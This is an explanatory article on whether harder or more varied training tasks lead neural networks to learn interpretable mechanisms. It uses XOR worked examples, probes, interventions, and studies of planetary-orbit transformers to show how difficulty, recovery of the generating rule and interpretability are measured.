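# Does task difficulty determine whether neural networks learn interpretable mechanisms?

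## The question and what its terms mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure finds these numbers by repeated correction on examples, and the people who run it usually do not know how the finished network arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the internal workings of trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field's targets as features, circuits (connected parts of a network that do one job together) and learned algorithms. It adds that researchers have mostly described what networks learn, which leaves much to study about why they learn it.

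Task difficulty may help explain why some networks learn interpretable mechanisms and others don't. On an easy or repetitive task, a network can achieve low error with memorised answers or a rule of thumb. On a harder or more varied task, it might achieve low error only by learning the rule that produced the data. That rule might also be easier for a person to recognise inside the network than a collection of special cases. These are separate claims, as a very small example can show.

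### A rule, a shortcut and 5% error

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function of two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Its output y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in a training set generated by this rule, x1 is 1 in 50% of the examples, but x2 is 0 in 95%.

| x1 | x2 | True y | Answer of "y = x1" | Share of training data | Share with x2 balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
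| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 25% |

The rule "y = x1" does not use x2 and is wrong exactly when x2 is 1. Its error is therefore 5% on the training data, where 5% of examples have x2 = 1, and 50% when x2 is balanced, the same as a coin flip.

The generating process is the rule or hidden variables that produced the data, which here is XOR. A shortcut is a rule, such as "y = x1", that has low error on the training data but differs from the generating process on other data. Some shortcuts are closer to the generating process than others. Unlike "y = x1", the rule "y = x1 OR x2" uses x2 and fails only on the last row of the table, so its error is 2.5% in training and 25% on balanced data.

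Real networks do this too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures of the same kind. When the shapes changed places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location rather than shape.

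### Training error and test error

Training starts from random weights. It runs the network on some examples and measures the error. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. Training shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the whole process many times. These changes depend only on the error, so any internal computation that produces the right answers is acceptable.

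Training error is the average error on the examples used in training. Low training error alone is weak evidence that a network has found a pattern. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that a network flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels can reach zero training error without finding one. Researchers therefore also measure the test error, which is the error on data held back from training.

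Test error reveals pure memorising but not the shortcut "y = x1". The held-back examples come from the same lopsided source as the training examples, so x2 is 1 in about 5% of them too, and the shortcut again has an error of about 5%. To detect it, researchers need a test with a different mix of cases, called an out-of-distribution test.

The 5% of training examples with x2 = 1 still push the weights away from the shortcut, and a network with enough units and training time can remove the remaining error. If x2 were 0 in every example, both rules would fit the data perfectly. Which rule the network learned would then depend on its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when several fit the data equally well.

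### What happens inside

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a network that computes XOR with two such units in a middle ("hidden") layer:

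- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

With both inputs at 0, h1 and h2 are 0 and so is y. With one input at 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and y is 1. With both at 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 2 − 2 = 0.

This sequence of steps is the network's mechanism. The pair (h1, h2) is its representation of the input, the pattern of internal activity that encodes the input. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become the pair (1, 0), so the hidden layer merges two cases that need the same answer. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the representation tracks. For example, h1 tracks how many inputs are 1.

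Another mechanism, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), gives the same outputs. Its first term is positive only for "x1 but not x2", and its second only for "x2 but not x1". Answering all four inputs correctly therefore doesn't show which of the two mechanisms a network contains.

### Finding the rule is not the same as being readable

A network has learned the generating process only if it gives the same answers as that process wherever the process applies, including in cases that were rare in training. Under a stricter definition, the network's representation must also track the process's hidden variables. A network is interpretable only if there is a description of it that a person can follow and that correctly predicts what the network does, including its mistakes.

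A network that computes "y = x1" has not learned XOR, but it is interpretable because anyone can describe it in one line and predict every error it will make.

Language models are a larger example, since a person can read much of their mechanism for arithmetic but does not find the rule of arithmetic there. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the units that produce answers to short sums such as "226 − 68 =". They found many that respond to a simple trigger. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The correct answer, 158, wins because many such units each add a little to its score. The researchers could match 91% of the most important units for each arithmetic operation to a rule of this type, but they found no general procedure of the kind children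 learn at school. They called the result a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which disabling such units badly damaged a model's arithmetic and left many of its other abilities comparatively intact.

Adding a thousand hidden units in pairs to the two-unit XOR network gives the reverse case. The two units in each pair have the same random input weights, but one adds its activity to the output and the other subtracts it. Their contributions cancel, so the network still computes XOR exactly. Someone who inspects the units one by one now finds a thousand active units that play no part in computing the answer.

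Training can also produce tangled mechanisms that no simple trick explains. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that take the position of a pixel and return its colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull, but one came from an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder and the other from conventional training towards the finished picture. Each hidden unit's activity across all positions forms a picture, so the researchers could inspect every step directly. The evolved network was close to modular, while the conventionally trained one had split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ones together. These are toy networks, and the two search methods differ in many ways, but the task was identical, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference.

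A readable network can still have more than one reading. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, then searched exhaustively for explanations that state which algorithm the network runs and where it runs. They found 85 sub-networks that each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each one as a set of logic gates.

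### Four meanings of "hard"

People who call a task hard may mean any of four things, and the XOR example can be made harder in each of these ways.

Training data can be made more varied, for example by raising the share of examples with x2 = 1 from 5% to 50%. The function stays just as simple, but the shortcut's training error rises from 5% to 50%. More variety should remove shortcuts, but only those that fail in the added situations. It doesn't directly imply anything about how tidy the surviving mechanism will be.

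A network can also be required to do more tasks at once, such as outputting AND, OR and XOR together. The two hidden units from before are enough, since h2 is AND, h1 − h2 is OR, and h1 − 2·h2 is XOR. We would expect the tasks to share parts, with fewer ways to arrange them. Méloux and colleagues found something similar when they trained small networks on one to six logic gates in parallel. The number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, with no clear change after that. But adding tasks does not make up for a lack of variety in the data. On the lopsided data, x1 is still a simple stand-in for both OR and XOR, and a constant 0 is one for AND.

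A task can be harder because the function to be learned is more complex. Suppose y is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and there are ten inputs instead of two. On balanced data, any rule that omits even one input is right only half the time, so the obvious shortcuts fail. But the mechanism now has to combine ten inputs, which gives a person more to follow. With few training examples, a network may also reach low training error more easily by storing the answers than by finding the rule. This computational difficulty can be measured in several ways. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) counts the non-linear units that a task forces a layer to use.

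Difficulty can mean a larger demand relative to capacity, which is how much a network of a given size can compute or store. In this sense, the same task becomes harder when the network shrinks. A single unit that outputs 1 when its weighted sum passes a threshold cannot compute XOR, because no straight line separates the two inputs that need a 1 from the two that need a 0. Its lowest possible error on the lopsided data is 2.5%, which it reaches with a rule such as OR. Too little capacity therefore forces a shortcut, however varied the data. With plenty of spare capacity, the problem is that a network can have many more readings. When Méloux and colleagues widened their hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings they found by starting from sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000.

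It matters which of these a study changes, and many studies change several at once. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step. One way they made a task harder was to add independent copies of it for the same network to handle. With the number of units fixed, this increases both the number of simultaneous tasks and the demand on the network's capacity. They also varied network size separately and found that larger networks resembled each other more. This does not necessarily conflict with the sharp increase in explanations for wider XOR networks, because Huang and colleagues compared networks with one another, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit a single network.

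### Where researchers disagree

The optimistic view is that hard or varied tasks force networks to learn general solutions, and that general solutions are interpretable. According to the contravariance principle, each added demand rules out some solutions, so those that remain should be few and similar. *Understanding RL Vision* proposes a related conjecture, the diversity hypothesis, which ties interpretable features directly to varied training data. The argument is strongest against shortcuts, where the arithmetic of the XOR table is hard to dispute. The step from general to interpretable is weaker, since the padded XOR network is fully general but hard to interpret.

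Others think that inductive bias, architecture and training method matter more than the task. The stars and moons example is good evidence for this view. The network that relied on location was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel position. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, would have ruled out that shortcut with no change to the data. They also argue that very large datasets still contain shortcuts, and that data alone rarely determine which rule a network learns. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) offers similar evidence from simulated planets, where whether Newton's law appeared inside the network depended on how much of a planet's past path it received. A defender of the hopeful view can reply that moving the stars around in the training pictures would also have removed the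 location shortcut. Both remedies can work, and the disagreement is over which matters more in practice.

A third group expects harder tasks to make networks less readable. A more complex function needs more parts, and a network short of capacity may have to use the same units for several unrelated features. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained identical small networks on easy and hard pairs of images. For handwritten digits, the hard pair was 7 and 9. They then replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. The networks for easy pairs still worked well, while those for hard pairs dropped to chance, apparently because the harder distinction relied on finer detail in the weights. This result shows that the networks for hard pairs were more fragile, but a fragile mechanism can still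 be readable.

Huang and colleagues found that networks trained separately on harder tasks were more alike in how their activity unfolds over time but less alike in their weights. They measured how similar the networks were, not how easy they were to interpret. But on a harder task, an explanation of one network's activity is more likely to apply to another network, while an explanation of its weights is less likely to.

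## How studies measure difficulty, recovery of the generating process and interpretability

A study of whether harder tasks lead to interpretable mechanisms has to measure how hard a task is, whether a network has recovered the generating process, and whether people can understand the mechanism. Researchers have no standard way to measure any of these, so two studies may seem to disagree only because they measured them differently.

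### Scales for difficulty

Some difficulty scales are counts of the different situations in the training data (such as the levels of a video game) or of the tasks that one network has to do. Others depend on how similar the classes are. Jankowski and colleagues chose easy and hard pairs of images using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They used 1 − SSIM as the distance between two classes. Among handwritten digits, this distance was largest for 0 and 7 and smallest for 7 and 9.

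Polynomial degree measures the complexity of the function itself. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, write each input as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. Every function of such inputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum of terms, each a number times a product of some of the inputs. The degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. The shortcut "y = x1" has degree 1. XOR becomes y = −x1·x2, which has degree 2, and the ten-input version of XOR has degree 10.

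Yamins and Nayebi define the number of non-linear units a layer requires, m(ε), as the smallest k for which some network that uses at most k non-linear units in that layer has a loss of at most ε. A ReLU unit counts as used only if the data fall on both sides of its threshold and the next layer receives its output.

Polynomial degree and the number of required units can rank the same tasks differently. With inputs of ±1, AND is (x1 + x2 + x1·x2 − 1)/2, so it has degree 2, as XOR does, but AND needs only one ReLU unit and XOR needs two. The number of required units also depends on how much error the researcher accepts. If 5% is acceptable on the lopsided XOR data, the shortcut "y = x1" is sufficient, and XOR has a difficulty of zero by this measure.

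| Scale | How to compute it | Where it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training situations | Count the distinct levels, scenes or starting conditions | *Understanding RL Vision* | Near-copies raise the count but add little variety |
| Number of tasks | Count the functions that one network learns together | Méloux and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Every added task also takes up capacity |
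| Similarity of the classes | 1 − SSIM for two classes of images; smaller is harder | Jankowski and colleagues | Two classes can look alike overall and still differ in one obvious detail |
| Polynomial degree | Largest number of inputs multiplied in one term | Zhang and colleagues | AND and XOR get the same score |
| Units the task requires | Fewest used non-linear units with a loss of at most ε | Yamins and Nayebi | The answer changes with ε and the architecture, and a trained network may use many more |

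All five describe the task before training, but Jankowski and colleagues prefer to measure complexity by how much accuracy a trained network loses when they disturb its weights. This loss depends on the network as well as the task.

### Error on familiar and unfamiliar data

Test error is the easiest way to check whether a network has recovered the generating process. But a network can have low error on familiar data without recovering the process, as in the earlier XOR example. Low error on unfamiliar data rules out only the shortcuts that fail on that data. Suppose a researcher tests the XOR network on new data in which x2 is often 1 but the two inputs are never both 1. The shortcut "y = x1" would have high error, but "y = x1 OR x2" would have none. Researchers have to decide which situations count as unfamiliar, and they can easily leave out important ones, such as both inputs being 1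 in this example.

Even a perfect score in every situation does not identify the mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks of noisy units, one with loops and one without. At a fixed delay after the input, the probability of each possible output is exactly the same in both networks, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. When the researchers also recorded one internal unit, about 17 trials were enough to tell the networks apart with odds of 20 to 1.

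### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover some quantity q, such as a planet's distance from its star, from a network's internal activity. The researcher runs the trained network on many inputs with known values of q and records the activity h of one layer. On some of these inputs, the researcher fits weights w and a constant b so that the prediction q̂ = w·h + b comes close to q. The network itself does not change. The remaining inputs serve as the test, and the usual score is

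R² = 1 − [sum of (q − q̂)²] / [sum of (q − average q)²]

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. Worse probes have negative scores.

In the two-unit XOR network, a probe for x1 gets a middling score even though the hidden layer tracks only how many inputs are 1, because that count is correlated with x1. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a hidden pair (h1, h2), so the probe's best prediction for both is ½. It correctly predicts 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). The squared errors sum to ½ and the squared deviations of x1 from its mean sum to 1, so R² is 0.5.

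High scores need care too, because a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word, out of 45 options, from the activity of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only do well on this by memorising the list. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

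| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large one can memorise nearly anything. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when a probe has low selectivity, a researcher cannot tell whether it relied on the relevant structure or on something spurious.

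For quantities on a continuous scale, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly shuffles the target values and refits the probe, ten times over. Its score is 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the average shuffled error. A control can also test for one specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it.

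Control tasks assume that the network's activity contains no information about the random labels, but activity that identifies a word also identifies its random label. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on a control task, which would suggest that it is unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Another check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. One of its experiments used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal vectors of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes on the input vectors for the place names, before any layer had processed them, reached an R² of about 0.45. After the vectors passed through layers with random weights, R² was still about 0.38. The trained layers scored somewhat higher than the random ones, and the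 gap was clear towards the end of the network. That improvement is the evidence that training built a representation of space, and it is much smaller than the raw score.

Controls of this kind do not show that the network uses the quantity. For example, a network could compute "y = x1" and have a spare unit that copies x2. A probe for x2 would score a perfect 1, even though x2 has no effect on the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a successful probe supports the claim that a property is decodable from a layer, but no claim about what the layer computes.

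### Interventions

Researchers test whether a network uses a quantity by changing it inside the network and seeing how the output changes. The crudest method, ablation, sets some units to zero or to their average. An interchange intervention replaces the units' activity with their activity on another input. This is more informative because a hypothesis about the mechanism predicts what the new output should be.

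He and colleagues did this with 30 recurrent networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s is odd. For example, after a network has read 110, which has an even number of 1s, the researchers overwrite a set of its hidden units with their values from a run on 100, which has an odd number. The network then reads one more 1. The right answer without the swap would be "odd", but if the chosen units carry the running count, the network should now answer "even". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the fraction of many such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

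All 30 networks had perfect accuracy on the task, but the smallest set of units with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A difference of one or two units between networks trained on an easy task and a hard one could therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. The size of the smallest set also depends on the cut-off. In one language model, the smallest set above a 95% cut-off grew from two components to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed about the same.

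He and colleagues also worked out how many trials are needed to support a claim about a mechanism. If α is the acceptable risk of a false claim, the average number of trials is at least ln(1/α)/D*, where D* is the average information one trial gives for distinguishing the network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. For claims about the size of a set of units, D* shrinks with the square of the distance to the cut-off, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the minimum number of trials.

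Interventions are better evidence than probes, but researchers often draw stronger conclusions from them than they support. Joshi and colleagues point out that if swapping the values of some units changes the output, those units are sufficient to change it under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the network needs those units, or that no others could have the same effect. They compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They attributed this mostly to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

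### Several explanations of one network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how a network can have more than one valid explanation. The input is 0 or 1, two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is A OR B. A researcher tests each candidate explanation by switching off every unit outside it. The explanations that the network uses only A, only B, or both all pass, because either unit alone gives the right output. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves two candidates, since A and B are interchangeable.

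A richer intervention shows that both A and B affect the output. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B affected the output. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out the explanation that only A does, in the same way.

Many different explanations often pass interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on their small XOR network and found 159 ways to map them onto it that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 sub-networks that each performed the function of those layers perfectly. More data would not solve this, because the explanations fit equally well.

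Several descriptions of a network can be acceptable at once if they only have to predict what it does. But a claim that the network runs one particular algorithm, such as the law that generated its data, needs a comparison with rival algorithms, even if the proposed one scores perfectly. If the comparison doesn't rule out every rival, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the algorithms that remain.

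### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoid looking inside the network. They ask what a trained model assumes when it has to learn something new from a few examples. If the model has recovered the hidden states of the generating process, it should treat two inputs in the same state alike. For a process with a finite number of states, the test goes as follows:

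1. Give each true state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
2. Fit a fresh copy of the trained model to this dataset.
3. Record its predictions for inputs outside the dataset.
4. Repeat with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
5. Check how often pairs of inputs get the same prediction.

Write φ(x) for the true state of input x, and m_D(x) for the model's prediction after fitting dataset D. The two scores are

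R-IB = P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

where P is the share of cases, over all datasets and pairs of inputs, in which the predictions match. R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

In this example, inputs a1 and a2 belong to state A, and inputs b1 and b2 belong to state B. There are four equally likely ways to label the states. The table compares a perfect model with one that wrongly assigns a2 to state B.

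| Labels of the states | Perfect model predicts | Mistaken model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 for all four inputs | 0 for all four inputs |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 for a1 and a2, 1 for b1 and b2 | 0 for a1, 1 for the other three |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 for a1 and a2, 0 for b1 and b2 | 1 for a1, 0 for the other three |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 for all four inputs | 1 for all four inputs |

Two pairs share a state, so over four datasets there are 8 comparisons for R-IB. The perfect model's predictions match in all 8, so its R-IB is 1. The mistaken model's predictions match in all 4 comparisons of b1 and b2 but in only 2 of the 4 comparisons of a1 and a2, so its R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75.

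Four pairs come from different states, which makes 16 comparisons for D-IB. The perfect model's predictions match in 8 of them, because A and B get the same label by chance half the time. Its D-IB is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5. The mistaken model's predictions match in 12 because it always treats a2 like b1 and b2, so its D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

Neither score is enough alone. A model that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB of 1, but its D-IB is 0. A model that flips a coin for every input has a D-IB of 0.5 on average, the same as the perfect model, and only its R-IB of 0.5 distinguishes the two. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, but a model can still score high on one and low on the other. On the board game Othello, an untrained recurrent network scored 0.990 for D-IB and 0.228 for R-IB.

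When the states are continuous, as with the positions and speeds of planets, the researchers compare the model with an "oracle" that learns directly from the true states. The model should give two inputs similar predictions whenever the oracle does. A model of planetary orbits did poorly on this test, although its R² for positions in unseen solar systems was above 0.9999.

A linear probe may find several descriptions of the state in the same activity, but it cannot show which one the model relies on. The inductive bias probe has an advantage here, though a researcher still has to propose the states. A low score means that the model doesn't generalise by those states, but doesn't show what it does instead. Since step 2 changes the model's weights, a low score might also result from a fitting procedure that makes poor use of good representations.

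### Ratings by people

Unlike these instruments, human ratings directly measure whether a person can understand a network. Researchers can show people pictures or pieces of text that strongly activate a feature and ask whether the feature has a clear meaning. *Understanding RL Vision* used ratings to compare networks trained on different numbers of game levels.

Raters can easily mistake a plausible picture for a correct explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an experiment with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network. The maps could still look convincing after the researchers randomised the network's weights. Automating the ratings doesn't solve this, since Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated scores can also be high for random structure.

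Raters may also guess which condition a feature comes from. If networks with more varied training produce cleaner-looking pictures, a rater who knows the hypothesis may score them more generously. Hiding the labels helps only if raters can't tell the condition from the pictures. A sensible precaution is to include features from random networks and check how high they score.

A stricter test is to give people a description of a feature and have them predict which new inputs will activate it, or what the network will answer. This is closer to what "interpretable" should mean, although someone who can predict when a feature is active still doesn't know whether it affects the output. A mechanism can also be hard to understand even when each of its features is clear, because people can follow only a few interacting parts at once.

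### Comparing easy and hard tasks fairly

Even with good measures, a comparison between easy and hard tasks can mislead if the networks also differ in some other way. The most common such difference is error, since networks often finish training with higher error on a hard task, and a mechanism may look messy only because it is half-learned. Méloux and colleagues dealt with this by training networks on n logic gates until the total loss was below n × 0.001, which keeps the allowed error per gate constant.

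Two networks can have the same error without having made the same progress, though. An error of 5% on the lopsided XOR data can come from the shortcut, but on balanced data a network can only reach 5% by getting most of the cases with x2 = 1 right. Testing both networks on the same balanced data would give a fair comparison.

Capacity is harder to hold constant, because a harder task uses more of a fixed-size network's capacity. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, extra gates and extra units had opposite effects on the number of explanations, so a researcher who gives the harder task a larger network could see that number rise, fall or stay the same. The best remedy is to vary network size separately from task difficulty. Jankowski and colleagues repeated their comparison with 32 and 128 hidden units instead of 64 and found similar trends, which makes capacity a less likely explanation of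 their result.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that many earlier studies did not separate a feature's complexity from its usefulness. If the simple feature in a dataset also best predicts the answer, a network may represent it strongly because it is simple or because it is useful. The paper also warns against treating the features that vary most in a network's activity as the most important, because complexity and the order of learning also affect that variation.

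## Accurate prediction without the underlying law: planetary orbits and board games

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions well before anyone knew what moved them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet travels along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a force, F = G·m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers situations that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as two planets pulling on each other. Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict positions, as Kepler had, and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law.

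### Good orbits, bad forces

Their network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer predicts the next item, or token, in a sequence from the earlier tokens in its context, the stretch of the sequence it can process at once. Each training sequence recorded the positions of the sun and up to ten planets in a simulated solar system, at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the sun, into 7,000 bins, and the network had to pick the right bin. The training data covered 10 million solar systems and totaled 20 billion tokens.

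The trained network, with 109 million weights, predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. Compared with a forecast that the planet stays where it is, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, and gave it the correct answer at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest one in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem because they do not change during an orbit. The correct answer is then an arrow that points at the sun and whose length decreases with the square of the planet's distance from it.

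The network's arrows were poor. The researchers tried a simple method that looks up the two labelled points with the most similar true positions, velocities and masses. It did well with the same 1% of answers, so the examples were enough for a learner that starts from the right variables.

In a second test, the network had to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. The researchers ran a symbolic regression on its answers, which is a computer search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. They repeated this for five random samples of the answers:

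| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m1·m2/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the answers of the simple look-up method, it found Newton's law all five times.

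Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples come from the same fine-tuned network. If no short formula describes that network's answers, the search will return whichever formula happens to fit each sample slightly better than the others, and that formula will vary between samples. The table is therefore strong evidence that the network's forces do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network contains five different laws.

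A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, which complicates this second test because the mass cannot be inferred from the positions. The researchers partly addressed this by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each visibly moves the other. The search then returned m1/e^r, which is still incorrect.

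Three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, mostly did poorly on a small version of the test. Each was given an orbit and ten force values, without labelling them as forces. The models had certainly seen Newton's law in their training text, so a model can have a law available and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

### Why orbits do not require the force law

With the sun at the origin, every point (x, y) on an elliptical orbit satisfies

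r = p + b·x + c·y

where r is the distance from the sun, and p, b and c are fixed numbers for that orbit. Three earlier positions are enough to work out p, b and c, and therefore the whole ellipse. Kepler also found that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which determines how far along the ellipse the planet will be at the next step. A network could predict every position in this way without representing a mass or a force.

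Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so the simulated orbits are perfect ellipses and this method never fails on them. Their program computed the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which relates time to position along an ellipse. As in the XOR example when x2 is always 0, two rules fit the data equally well, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. The data cover ten million solar systems but lack the variety needed to distinguish Kepler's laws from Newton's.

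### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context

*From Kepler to Newton*, a direct reply to these experiments, first reports that Vafa and colleagues' network represented space poorly. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own, initially random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from data that two neighbouring bins are close together. A linear probe fitted to these lists in the published network recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds of points. Without accurate coordinates, a network will struggle to calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on it.

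Smaller experiments with sine waves showed how the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Finer bins allow more precise predictions but make the map harder to learn.

The poor map is probably only part of the explanation. The same network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have recovered the coordinates well enough to do so. The paper also acknowledges that a network could store the map in a form that a linear probe would miss.

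The researchers then removed the bins and gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then build up when a network predicts many steps ahead, because it has to use its own predictions as inputs, and the predicted planet eventually falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks much more robust. With a suitable amount of noise, they predicted better than networks with bins at every amount of data tested.

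But a good map and stable predictions did not produce Newton's law. That depended on the length of the context. The researchers trained networks on orbits of 100 positions each and used linear probes to look for the force and for the numbers that describe the ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Positions in the context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
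| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it. Two positions are too few to do this by geometry alone, but they are enough for Newton's method. If the last two positions are r₀ and r₁, and a is the acceleration that gravity causes at r₁, the next position after a short time Δt is approximately

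r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. The ellipse gives better predictions because it averages over many noisy positions, while Newton's method uses the last two.

Two details limit this result. First, these simulations kept the strength of the sun's gravity the same in every orbit, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the star. Two positions are not enough to determine that mass. The network would need at least a third to calculate how strongly the path bends, so a context of two would not solve the original problem. Second, the evidence comes only from linear probes, without interventions. With constant gravity, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input. Some of the R² of 0.9 for the long context may therefore come from the input rather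 than from anything the network learned, and running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much.

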